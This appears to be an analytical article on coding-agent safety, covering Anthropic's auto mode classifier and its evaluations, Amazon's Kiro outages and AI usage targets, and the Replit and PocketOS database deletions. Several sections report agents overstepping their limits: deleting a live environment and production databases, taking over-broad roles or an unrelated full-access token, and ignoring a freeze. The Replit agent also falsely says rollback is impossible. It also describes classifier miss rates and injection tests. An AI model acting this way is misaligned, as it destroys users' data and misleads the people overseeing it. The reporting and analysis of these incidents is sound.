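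Each check starts with a fast first pass that gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If the first pass flags the action, a slower second pass reasons about the same information and can reverse the decision. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first pass alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second pass cut this to 0.4%.

When the classifier blocks something, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. If it is running as a script with nobody to ask, it stops. In September Anthropic also put a two-minute limit on prompts about certain dangerous deletions. Like the July timer, this limit keeps an unattended session going, but if nobody answers in time, Claude Code refuses the command.

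Companies can specify which systems the classifier should trust and add their own rules. By August, Anthropic had also designated some actions that auto mode should never approve, such as sending secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic uses auto mode for its own coding and has described three cases in which it helped. In one, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, but it chose a role with full administrative control. In another, the agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier blocked both attempts. These cases show that a capable agent still makes expensive mistakes and that the classifier can stop them from taking effect.

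### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier engineering account. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone doesn't show this, because most commands are safe. If one command in 2,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.95% of them.

The contrast with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of these rejections will reflect design preferences rather than safety concerns, but they show that the same users push back when they can understand what they are approving and their answer matters to the work. Permission prompts often don't meet either condition. Hightower (2026), who thinks auto mode is a lot safer than human approval, describes the problem as trying to decipher an eight-line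 command that looks like "line noise".

Users' settings are stronger evidence of approval fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. The old default had therefore stopped protecting anyone in many sessions.

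### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

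The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, so readers can calculate how often both or neither did.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The sample is too large for chance to explain the gap. The testers did about as badly as the inattentive reviewer in the refund example, who caught 15%. The table also shows that they would have added little as a second line of defence. If either a tester's rejection or an automatic block had been enough to stop a command, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been caught. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the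 classifier to catch seem to have been hard for people too.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue explains little of the gap between testers and auto mode, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. This suggests that the prompts were hard to judge or that testers had little reason to try.

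The participants had less reason to be careful than most developers. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own code, and would have lost nothing if a database there had been deleted. A developer who recognises the name of the company's customer database may also notice a threat to it that a stranger would miss. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The true catch rate for developers at work could well be higher than 13.6%, but it would need to be several times higher to approach 89%.

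The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The case therefore also depends on the separate false alarm rate of 0.4%. Anthropic cites blocks in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto as a sign that auto mode is working, but the false alarm rate weakens this evidence. If a session had 26 harmless actions, each with a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, it would have about a 10% chance of including a block.

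### How much the classifier misses

The share of dangerous actions that auto mode misses varies a good deal between tests.

| Test | Number of cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what Anthropic employees wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the classifier | Not given | 7% |

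The first row is probably the most relevant to a company whose main worry is an overenthusiastic agent. It covers real cases in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, even if they were a random sample. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It found that in the missed cases the classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The figure comes from an earlier version, so it may be out of date.

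Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier and never had access to the others. On the attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate in normal use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

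A second outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions planted in the material an agent reads could make it harm its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, which uses a similar automatic reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode's checks off, so the models' own resistance accounted for nearly all of the good result. The test also included no human reviewers, so it can't show whether auto mode is better than manual approval.

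### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Its researchers had an AI model grade the harm in each session from 0, for something easy to undo within the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

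Unrequested harm at level 7 or above appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested. Unlike the tester study, this comparison involved developers with their own projects at stake.

However, developers chose auto mode themselves rather than being assigned to it at random, so those who used it may have been more skilled or have worked on different tasks. Some manual sessions may also have involved little manual approval, because many users had set rules telling Claude Code not to ask about broad groups of commands. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so part of its advantage may come from removing users' exceptions, which Anthropic could also have done in manual mode.

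The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse overall. The ranking reverses if auto mode sessions are more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. A ratio that high may be unlikely, but blocked actions could plausibly cause sessions to be flagged. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates, though they would be easy to publish.

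Total harm can rise even when harm per session falls, if agents do much more work. Taking the percentages at face value, auto mode would have to lead to 2.6 times as many comparable sessions to cancel its advantage. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. If serious harm rose in proportion, the 2.4% rate would be equivalent to 3%, still less than half of 6.3%. Extra work by existing users is therefore unlikely to outweigh a real benefit of this size. The larger risk is that companies start using agents on systems where they would never have allowed them under manual approval, because those uses have no manual sessions to compare with.

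### The alternative Anthropic did not test

Anthropic compared auto mode with people who face a prompt for nearly every command, rather than with people who face a few well-chosen prompts. Its results suggest at least one way to choose those prompts.

On the 52 real cases, the fast first pass missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions. The second pass cleared about 10% of the dangerous actions after the first had flagged them, which raised the miss rate to 17%. Claude Code could send these disputed cases to a person instead, which would mean about 81 prompts for every 1,000 harmless actions. A reviewer who caught half of the dangerous actions among them would lower the miss rate to about 12%. As in the earlier cost model, whether that is worth the interruptions depends on the loss at stake. It might be for changes to a live payment system.

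A tester who caught only 17% of the dangerous commands in this group would add less than two points, so the reviewing would also have to improve. The plan rejections suggest one way to improve it. A developer can already review a plan in ordinary language and then let the agent carry it out in auto mode, which asks for human attention where users seem most willing to give it. Someone who approves a sensible plan can still miss a dangerous step in its execution, and the classifier could help catch that step.

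Companies can also test their own reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that a firm should have to provide evidence for any claim that people control an agent through approvals. The evidence would include how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice deliberately incorrect proposals, which the firm has arranged to block. Anthropic's experiment ran this kind of test on strangers, and an employer could run it on the engineers who approve its production changes.

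### Who gains from the new default

Anthropic benefits when agents spend less time waiting, because it charges API customers by the amount of text its models process. Its announcement says that auto mode makes models built for long tasks "more practical to leave running for hours", and promotes the 25% rise in pull requests as a benefit to customers. That figure compares companies that chose auto mode with others, so part of the difference may be due to more active teams choosing it. It also doesn't measure whether the pull requests were useful. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a marketing article published the same day as the announcement, describes human oversight as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

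Making auto mode the default is also an effective way to get people to use it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and many will never open its permission settings. Vonk had switched to auto mode by choice in June, but in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) still saw the August change as different, because a default also applies to people who never thought about it.

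The new default also had its most direct effect on users auto mode was not mainly meant for. Anthropic's engineering account says the mode is mainly for developers who had turned every check off, and it is clearly an improvement for them. But users who had made that their standard setting kept it unless they agreed to switch. The default automatically switched users who had never chosen a starting mode and still received manual prompts. Most of them probably reviewed the prompts poorly and became safer with auto mode. For those who approved each action with care, the same account calls auto mode "arguably a regression".

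Commercial interest does not make the evidence false, and Anthropic disclosed much that a purely promotional account would have left out. It published the 17% miss rate and explained the cause. It stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra processing, and by late September had done the same for most other customers, so nobody on those plans saves money by turning the check off. It also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But auto mode is the default, so a company that follows this advice has to change a setting or write a rule, and one that has never heard of it will start those sessions in auto mode.

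Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, similarly complained after the default reached every plan that it may have loosened a team's safety posture "without anyone signing off on it." Ganglani advised teams to check which version they run, decide whether they want automatic approval, and use enforced rules instead of written instructions to the agent to block anything that must never happen. Hightower held the opposite view of auto mode's safety but reached much the same practical conclusion, warning that most teams had not adapted their safeguards when the job of catching dangerous commands moved from the developer to the classifier.

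## Amazon's AI usage targets and the outages of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic widened its agent's autonomy by changing a default setting. Amazon, which also sells a coding agent, set a target for how many of its developers should use AI each week and tracked whether they did. In December 2025 Amazon's agent, Kiro, reportedly deleted part of a live system, and in March 2026 Amazon's shopping site failed several times in a week. No published evidence shows that the target caused any of these failures, though it is clearer how an agent came to change a live system without a second person's approval.

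### The push to use Kiro

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched the AI coding tool Kiro in July 2025. In November two senior vice-presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, made it Amazon's recommended tool, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors’, memo shows*. They wrote that the company did not plan to support additional third-party tools, and asked engineers for feedback to improve its own. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription, so engineers who used it were also helping to develop a commercial product.

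Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company had a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding tasks at least once a week, and that it was closely tracking adoption (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026) reports that managers could see their team's AI use on a dashboard, and that some aimed for at least 80% of their team to use it. One engineer's manager checked the figures daily. Another employee said that promotion documents now asked how the candidate had used AI.

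Amazon told Bansal that it doesn't mandate AI tools or instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations. Amazon's account and the employees' could both be true, since a manager who checks a dashboard every morning can create pressure without being instructed to. Bansal spoke to just over half a dozen current and former employees, which is enough to show that some teams felt this pressure but not how many.

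Some of the Amazon employees who resisted Kiro wanted a different agent. Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*, which summarises a Business Insider report, says that about 1,500 employees in one internal forum thread endorsed formally adopting Anthropic's rival tool. About 70% of Amazon's software engineers used Kiro in January.

### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

In mid-December AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to the system behind Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running software and settings the service depended on. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

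Amazon stresses that the failure affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, in mainland China, and prompted no customer inquiries. An AWS outage two months earlier did far more damage than the Kiro failure, taking ChatGPT and many other services offline for 15 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blamed the earlier outage on a bug in its automation software.

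Employees also described an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, the coding assistant Amazon relied on before Kiro. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the AI resolve a problem without intervening, and called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon at first told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told the technology site GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon and the employees therefore agree that a second incident happened but disagree about where.

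### Why nobody else had to approve the change

Two approval steps could have stopped Kiro in December. AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks its user for authorisation before any action unless the user configures it otherwise. Amazon's engineers also normally need a second person's approval for such changes.

The second gate failed because of the permissions Kiro was using. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineer was using a role (a named set of permissions) that was broader than Amazon expected, so Kiro could make the change without waiting for a colleague. Like the refund agent's $500 limit, the normal rule was a policy that the system did not enforce.

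It is less clear how the deletion passed the first gate. The engineer may have configured Kiro not to ask for approval, or may have approved the deletion without understanding it. The senior employee's remark about not intervening suggests the former. If so, someone chose to give the agent autonomy, and the excessive permissions made that choice more dangerous than it looked.

Amazon calls the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", but it could easily have been both. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and a careful reviewer could have refused it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer who knew the service might have looked for a smaller repair. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Outsiders would need the failure rates of changes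 made with and without AI to check this.

After the incident, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that the company had not specified who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered an agent's access. It also matters whether the peer reviews the access or the individual actions. A colleague who approves an engineer's access to Cost Explorer for an afternoon has not agreed to its deletion, but if an agent inherits that access, the approval could cover everything the agent does until the access ends.

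### The March meeting

In early March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices, and Amazon blamed an erroneous software deployment. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site that week. Treadwell, who oversees the technology behind the site, asked engineers to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting on March 10.

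The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that single faults did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also cited new uses of generative AI that did not yet have fully established safeguards. According to the newspaper, Treadwell said junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

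Someone removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. Fortune (2026) credits CNBC with discovering this, while Roytburg credits the Financial Times. The deletion is awkward for Amazon, but it doesn't show which version was right, because an editor might have removed either an embarrassing finding or an early guess that turned out to be wrong.

Amazon responded in a public statement that the meeting was routine and reviewed a few unrelated outages from a single week, none of them at AWS. It said that only one outage involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause of even that outage was unrelated to AI, because its own systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. The company said it had updated its internal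 guidance, but denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

Much of this statement can be true without contradicting the note. Amazon counted outages from one week, while the note described a pattern that Roytburg traces back to the third quarter of 2025. The categories also differ, because an engineer who acts on bad advice from an AI tool has arguably made an AI-assisted change even if the change contains no AI-written code.

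The figures for that week do not show that AI made outages more likely. If the four incidents are the ones Amazon reviewed, AI tools played a part in one of them. One in four would not be surprising at a company where most engineers use such tools, even if the tools had no effect on the failure rate.

The wiki incident was also a failure of human judgement, since a person acted on the tool's advice. A senior engineer's signature would have helped only if that engineer had known the wiki was out of date or had taken the time to check.

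Accounts of the sign-off rule conflict directly. In Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026), Amazon says that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon may have tightened its rules for all engineers, whether or not they used AI, which would let it truthfully deny having a separate rule for those who did. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents about a temporary programme meant to add "controlled friction" to software changes in roughly 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. Treadwell may also have proposed a special rule for AI users and then dropped it.

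| Claim | Amazon's position | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer failed in one region of mainland China in December | Confirms this, and calls the interruption brief | Both sides accept it; the figure of 13 hours comes from the reporting |
| An AI tool was involved | Confirms this, and calls it a coincidence | Both sides accept it |
| The engineer had unusually broad permissions | Gives this as the cause | Amazon's explanation, which fits the employees' account |
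| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Blames a misconfigured role instead of AI | Rests on unnamed sources |
| A second incident involved an AI tool | Says it happened outside AWS | Both sides accept the incident but dispute its location |
| A faulty software deployment took down the shopping site in March | Confirms this | Both sides accept it |
| AI-assisted changes contributed to a trend of retail incidents | Says AI tools were involved in one incident and did not cause it | Disputed |
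| AI-assisted changes by less senior engineers need senior sign-off | Denies this | Disputed |

### What a usage target rewards

A developer can meet a weekly target by asking Kiro for one small function and checking every line of it. The target gives nobody a direct reason to turn off permission prompts, broaden a role or avoid a colleague's review. No source connects the target to the role that Kiro used in December. The Financial Times reported the target in February without giving its starting date, so it is unclear which came first.

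The target could still have raised the risk indirectly. If some engineers' roles are too broad, wider use of agents means that more agents operate with those roles. A company that wants rapid adoption therefore needs to correct its roles first, and a usage target doesn't show whether it has.

Job cuts may also have added pressure. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts left their units with more incidents each day that needed a rapid response. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages. But an engineer with more incidents to handle has less time to review each repair and more reason to leave one to an agent. This explanation for the December failure is at least as plausible as the usage target, but neither has been proven.

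Measuring how much employees use AI creates a stronger incentive to remove approvals. An agent uses fewer tokens, the units of text that AI models process, when it has to wait for a person, so an employee ranked by token use gains by letting it run. Amazon had such a ranking, called KiroRank. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that some workers gave agents meaningless work to climb it.

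Some Amazon employees used MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents that carry out tasks in workplace software. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) says employees saw colleagues use it for unnecessary activity to increase their token counts. An unnecessary task has no benefit that would justify even a small risk of the agent damaging something.

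Roytburg (2026) reports in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* that Amazon told employees token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching anyway. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated on the ranking after management complained that they weren't using AI enough.

### What Amazon changed later

Amazon closed KiroRank on May 29, 2026, the Miami Herald reports. Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." A spokesperson described the ranking as an informal tracker that a group of employees had built. Amazon kept its broader target, which by then was for more than 80% of developers to use AI. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports that Amazon also opened Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to its engineers, though the company said 83% of them were using Kiro.

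*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in October Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers above the amount of AI they use. In the accompanying memo, which appears in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), senior engineers call measures such as token use and tool adoption deeply flawed and warn that using them as targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complex. They still expect the measures to correlate well with useful output for some time. They may be right about productivity, but a team's output doesn't show how often its agents act on live systems without review.

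Amazon has meanwhile continued to build tools for less supervised work, and AWS publishes a scheme for widening agents' authority in stages. In August, AWS released Kiro Crew, free software for running several Kiro agents at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) reports that developers can leave the agents to investigate incidents, among other jobs, without active supervision. This need not repeat the December mistake, because an agent can investigate with permission only to read logs and leave a person to approve the repair.

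### Usage targets at other firms

The best evidence on how employees respond to a usage target comes from a large medical-device company that required roughly 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that many more people tried the assistant, but monthly query counts clustered right at 200 and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

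The company then halved the target at different times in different branches, which let the researchers estimate the effect. Queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%. A moderate target seems to have kept most of the real use while wasting much less time. But these employees were padding their counts with queries to an assistant. Padding with agents that can change files or send messages could cause harm beyond wasted time.

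An employee at Meta built a ranking of about 85,000 colleagues by token use. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and was taken down after press coverage. Token use may have had more serious consequences at Meta than at Amazon. Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Meta made "AI-driven impact" a focus of its 2026 performance reviews. It also describes a lawsuit in which 26 employees allege that Meta considered token use when choosing whom to lay off, and kept counting it while people were on medical or maternity leave.

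Some employers set targets for the share of work that AI produces. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026) describes an internet company in Shenzhen that requires AI to generate more than 80% of each programmer's code and factors this into quarterly ratings. Programmers there complain that the tracking system counts some of their AI-generated code as handwritten. A target like this could discourage programmers from rewriting faulty AI code by hand, because doing so may lower their scores. The article also cites a Financial Times report that the consulting firm Accenture linked AI use to promotion.

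Suppliers have their own reasons to encourage heavy use. Nvidia makes the chips that process AI tokens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens, according to Tom's Hardware.

By mid-2026 some large employers were reconsidering their push for staff to use more AI, mainly because of the cost. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T had begun to cap employees' AI use. *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, 2026) also links the change in incentives to rising costs. A cap removes the reward for pointless activity, but an agent with an engineer's full permissions can still delete a live system on a small budget, because doing so takes very few tokens.

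## Two deleted databases and the safety claims of the tools involved

Amazon owned both the Kiro agent and the servers when Kiro deleted part of a live system, and could repair the damage itself. Smaller firms usually rent both agents and servers, and rely on the vendors' claims about them. Coding agents deleted the live databases of two such customers. The first, in July 2025, was Replit's agent, and the second, in April 2026, was running in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Both customers had given written instructions that should have prevented the deletions, and both eventually got their data back.

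### A freeze that existed only in words

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was testing how far he could get building a business application with Replit's agent. Customers describe what they want in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code. Replit also hosts the finished application and its database.

About nine days into the project, Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. danilchenko's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* lists the case first among four "production wipes" in ten months.

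The agent developed new features on the same database that the live application used, so its ordinary work required permission to change live data. Replit had no setting to withdraw that permission during a freeze, and Lemkin complained publicly that he had no way to enforce one.

The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database. He tried it anyway and recovered the data, which he could have lost permanently if he had believed the agent.

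Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began giving applications separate databases for development and live use, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separate databases protect a customer better than a more strongly worded freeze would, because an agent working on new code can no longer reach the live data.

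### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, used Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and kept the company's database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The most detailed account of the deletion is Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he wrote before he knew whether Railway could recover any of the data.

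The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. To do this, it looked for a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. The agent used the token to send Railway a single deletion command. The volume held the live database, which disappeared along with every recent backup that PocketOS could see. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

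The next morning, staff at rental offices had no record of the customers who arrived to collect vehicles. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the weekend reconstructing newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Reports disagree about the date of the deletion. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but that day was a Saturday. Crane places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, so it happened on the 24th. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also gives the 24th. Crane published his post on the 25th.

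Accounts also disagree about how much data PocketOS lost. Ten days after the deletion, Chandler (2026) wrote in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the company had recovered from the three-month-old backup but still had significant gaps. This describes only the first weekend, because Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane and Railway both say this took 30 minutes once Crane was in contact with Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. Railway told Chandler that much of the earlier delay happened because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the case.

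Railway says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) says only that Railway recovered "a more recent backup". If that backup was some hours old, PocketOS would still have had to re-enter later bookings by hand. The permanent loss was probably small or nil, but neither company has published a comparison of the restored and deleted records.

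### Four chances to stop the deletion

The agent deleted the volume without being asked to. When Crane demanded an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Models write such explanations afterwards, from the session record and the question, though news coverage treated this one as a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but good evidence that it ran no check, because the session record would include one.

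According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, as it stood in October 2025, any terminal command needs approval by default, and the default settings also prevent arbitrary network requests. The deletion was a network request sent from a terminal, so Cursor should have asked someone to approve it. Either PocketOS had changed the defaults, someone approved the command, or the control failed. Crane didn't specify which in the post, although this matters most for judging Cursor. Crane later asked ABC News what happens "when there's not a human in the loop", which suggests that nobody at PocketOS was approving commands one by one.

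Railway deleted the volume immediately because the request came through its API. If the request had come through its dashboard, the web page where customers manage their servers, Railway would have kept the volume for 48 hours and let PocketOS cancel the deletion. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway also concedes that its process for creating tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to choose.

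PocketOS had left a token with access to its live system in a file the agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane accepts the first failing. According to PC Gamer, he wrote, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," but he also compared the vendors' missing safeguards to car airbags that don't exist.

Any one of these four safeguards could have prevented the loss, so blaming one doesn't excuse the others. But some would have been less of a burden than others. An approval prompt interrupts the developer every time and works only if the developer reads it. Railway's 48-hour delay, which the company had already built for its dashboard, avoids those interruptions and doesn't depend on anyone paying attention at the moment of the mistake.

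Human error alone would have justified extending the 48-hour window to the API. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer used the same API command to delete the wrong one of two volumes and lost a production database. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) does not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API deleted data permanently. The employee did not offer to recover the data, although Railway now says it keeps off-site disaster backups even for customers who have not set up any backups.

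### Why a written rule is weaker than a missing permission

An instruction gives a model more text to process. It makes some outputs less likely, but the model still has to recognise that the rule applies and get the facts right. Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* describes the rules that customers write for its agent as "suggestions, not guarantees".

The PocketOS agent shows how both steps can fail. One of the rules it quoted afterwards prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for keeping versions of code, and a request to delete a storage volume at a hosting company is not a git command. A person would see that the rule's purpose extended to such a deletion, even though its wording did not. The agent also wrote that it had assumed the volume was only for staging. If it did believe that, even a perfectly worded ban on deleting production data would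 not have stopped it, because it would have thought it was complying.

A permission check happens outside the model, so if the token had worked only for staging, Railway's server would have rejected the request regardless of the agent's assumptions about the volume. A correctly configured check also rejects every unauthorized request, however many the agent makes, while a model that rarely breaks a rule is still likely to break it eventually. If a model follows a rule in 99.9% of the situations where it might break it, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 independent situations is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

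Permissions can also fail as a safeguard, because an agent may have more of them than anyone intended. Crane thought of the token as a way to manage domains and never meant to give it to the agent. But Cursor's documentation says the agent normally runs with the user's own access to files and networks, with no security boundary between them. An agent that can read every file on a developer's computer in effect has every password stored there in plain text. The same thing happened at Amazon, where Kiro used an engineer's overly broad role. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told Hackread that the agent hadn't gone rogue but had "guessed wrong with root access."

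### What the vendors had claimed

Crane accuses the whole industry of marketing AI safety faster than it delivers it. The table compares what each vendor said before its incident with what its product did.

| Vendor | Earlier claim | What the product enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | "The safest place for vibe coding" (building software by describing it to an AI) | The agent could change the live database, and a freeze was only a request |
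| Cursor | Terminal commands need approval by default | Approval that users can switch off; no boundary between the agent and the user's account |
| Railway | Customers have 48 hours to undo a deletion | 48 hours in the dashboard, none through the API |

The charge fits Railway well. In an earlier article, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab announced the grace period for volumes without warning that it did not cover the API. The article's sample code does include a branch that deletes a volume immediately if nobody has requested a delay, but a customer would have had to read the code closely to notice. The article made the feature seem safer than Railway's technical documentation did, which correctly warned that the API command was permanent.

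Some of Crane's accusations against Railway are overstated. He wrote that every Railway token gives full access and that the company had never released narrower ones. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. A token limited to staging would have saved the database. Crane is still partly right, because Abdelwahab describes no ordinary token limited to one kind of action, such as managing domains. Crane also criticised Railway for promoting a new connection for AI agents the day before the deletion, but the agent didn't use it.

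Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the API. The description of the token is accurate, but "rogue" puts too much emphasis on the AI, because an ordinary customer had lost data the same way eleven days earlier.

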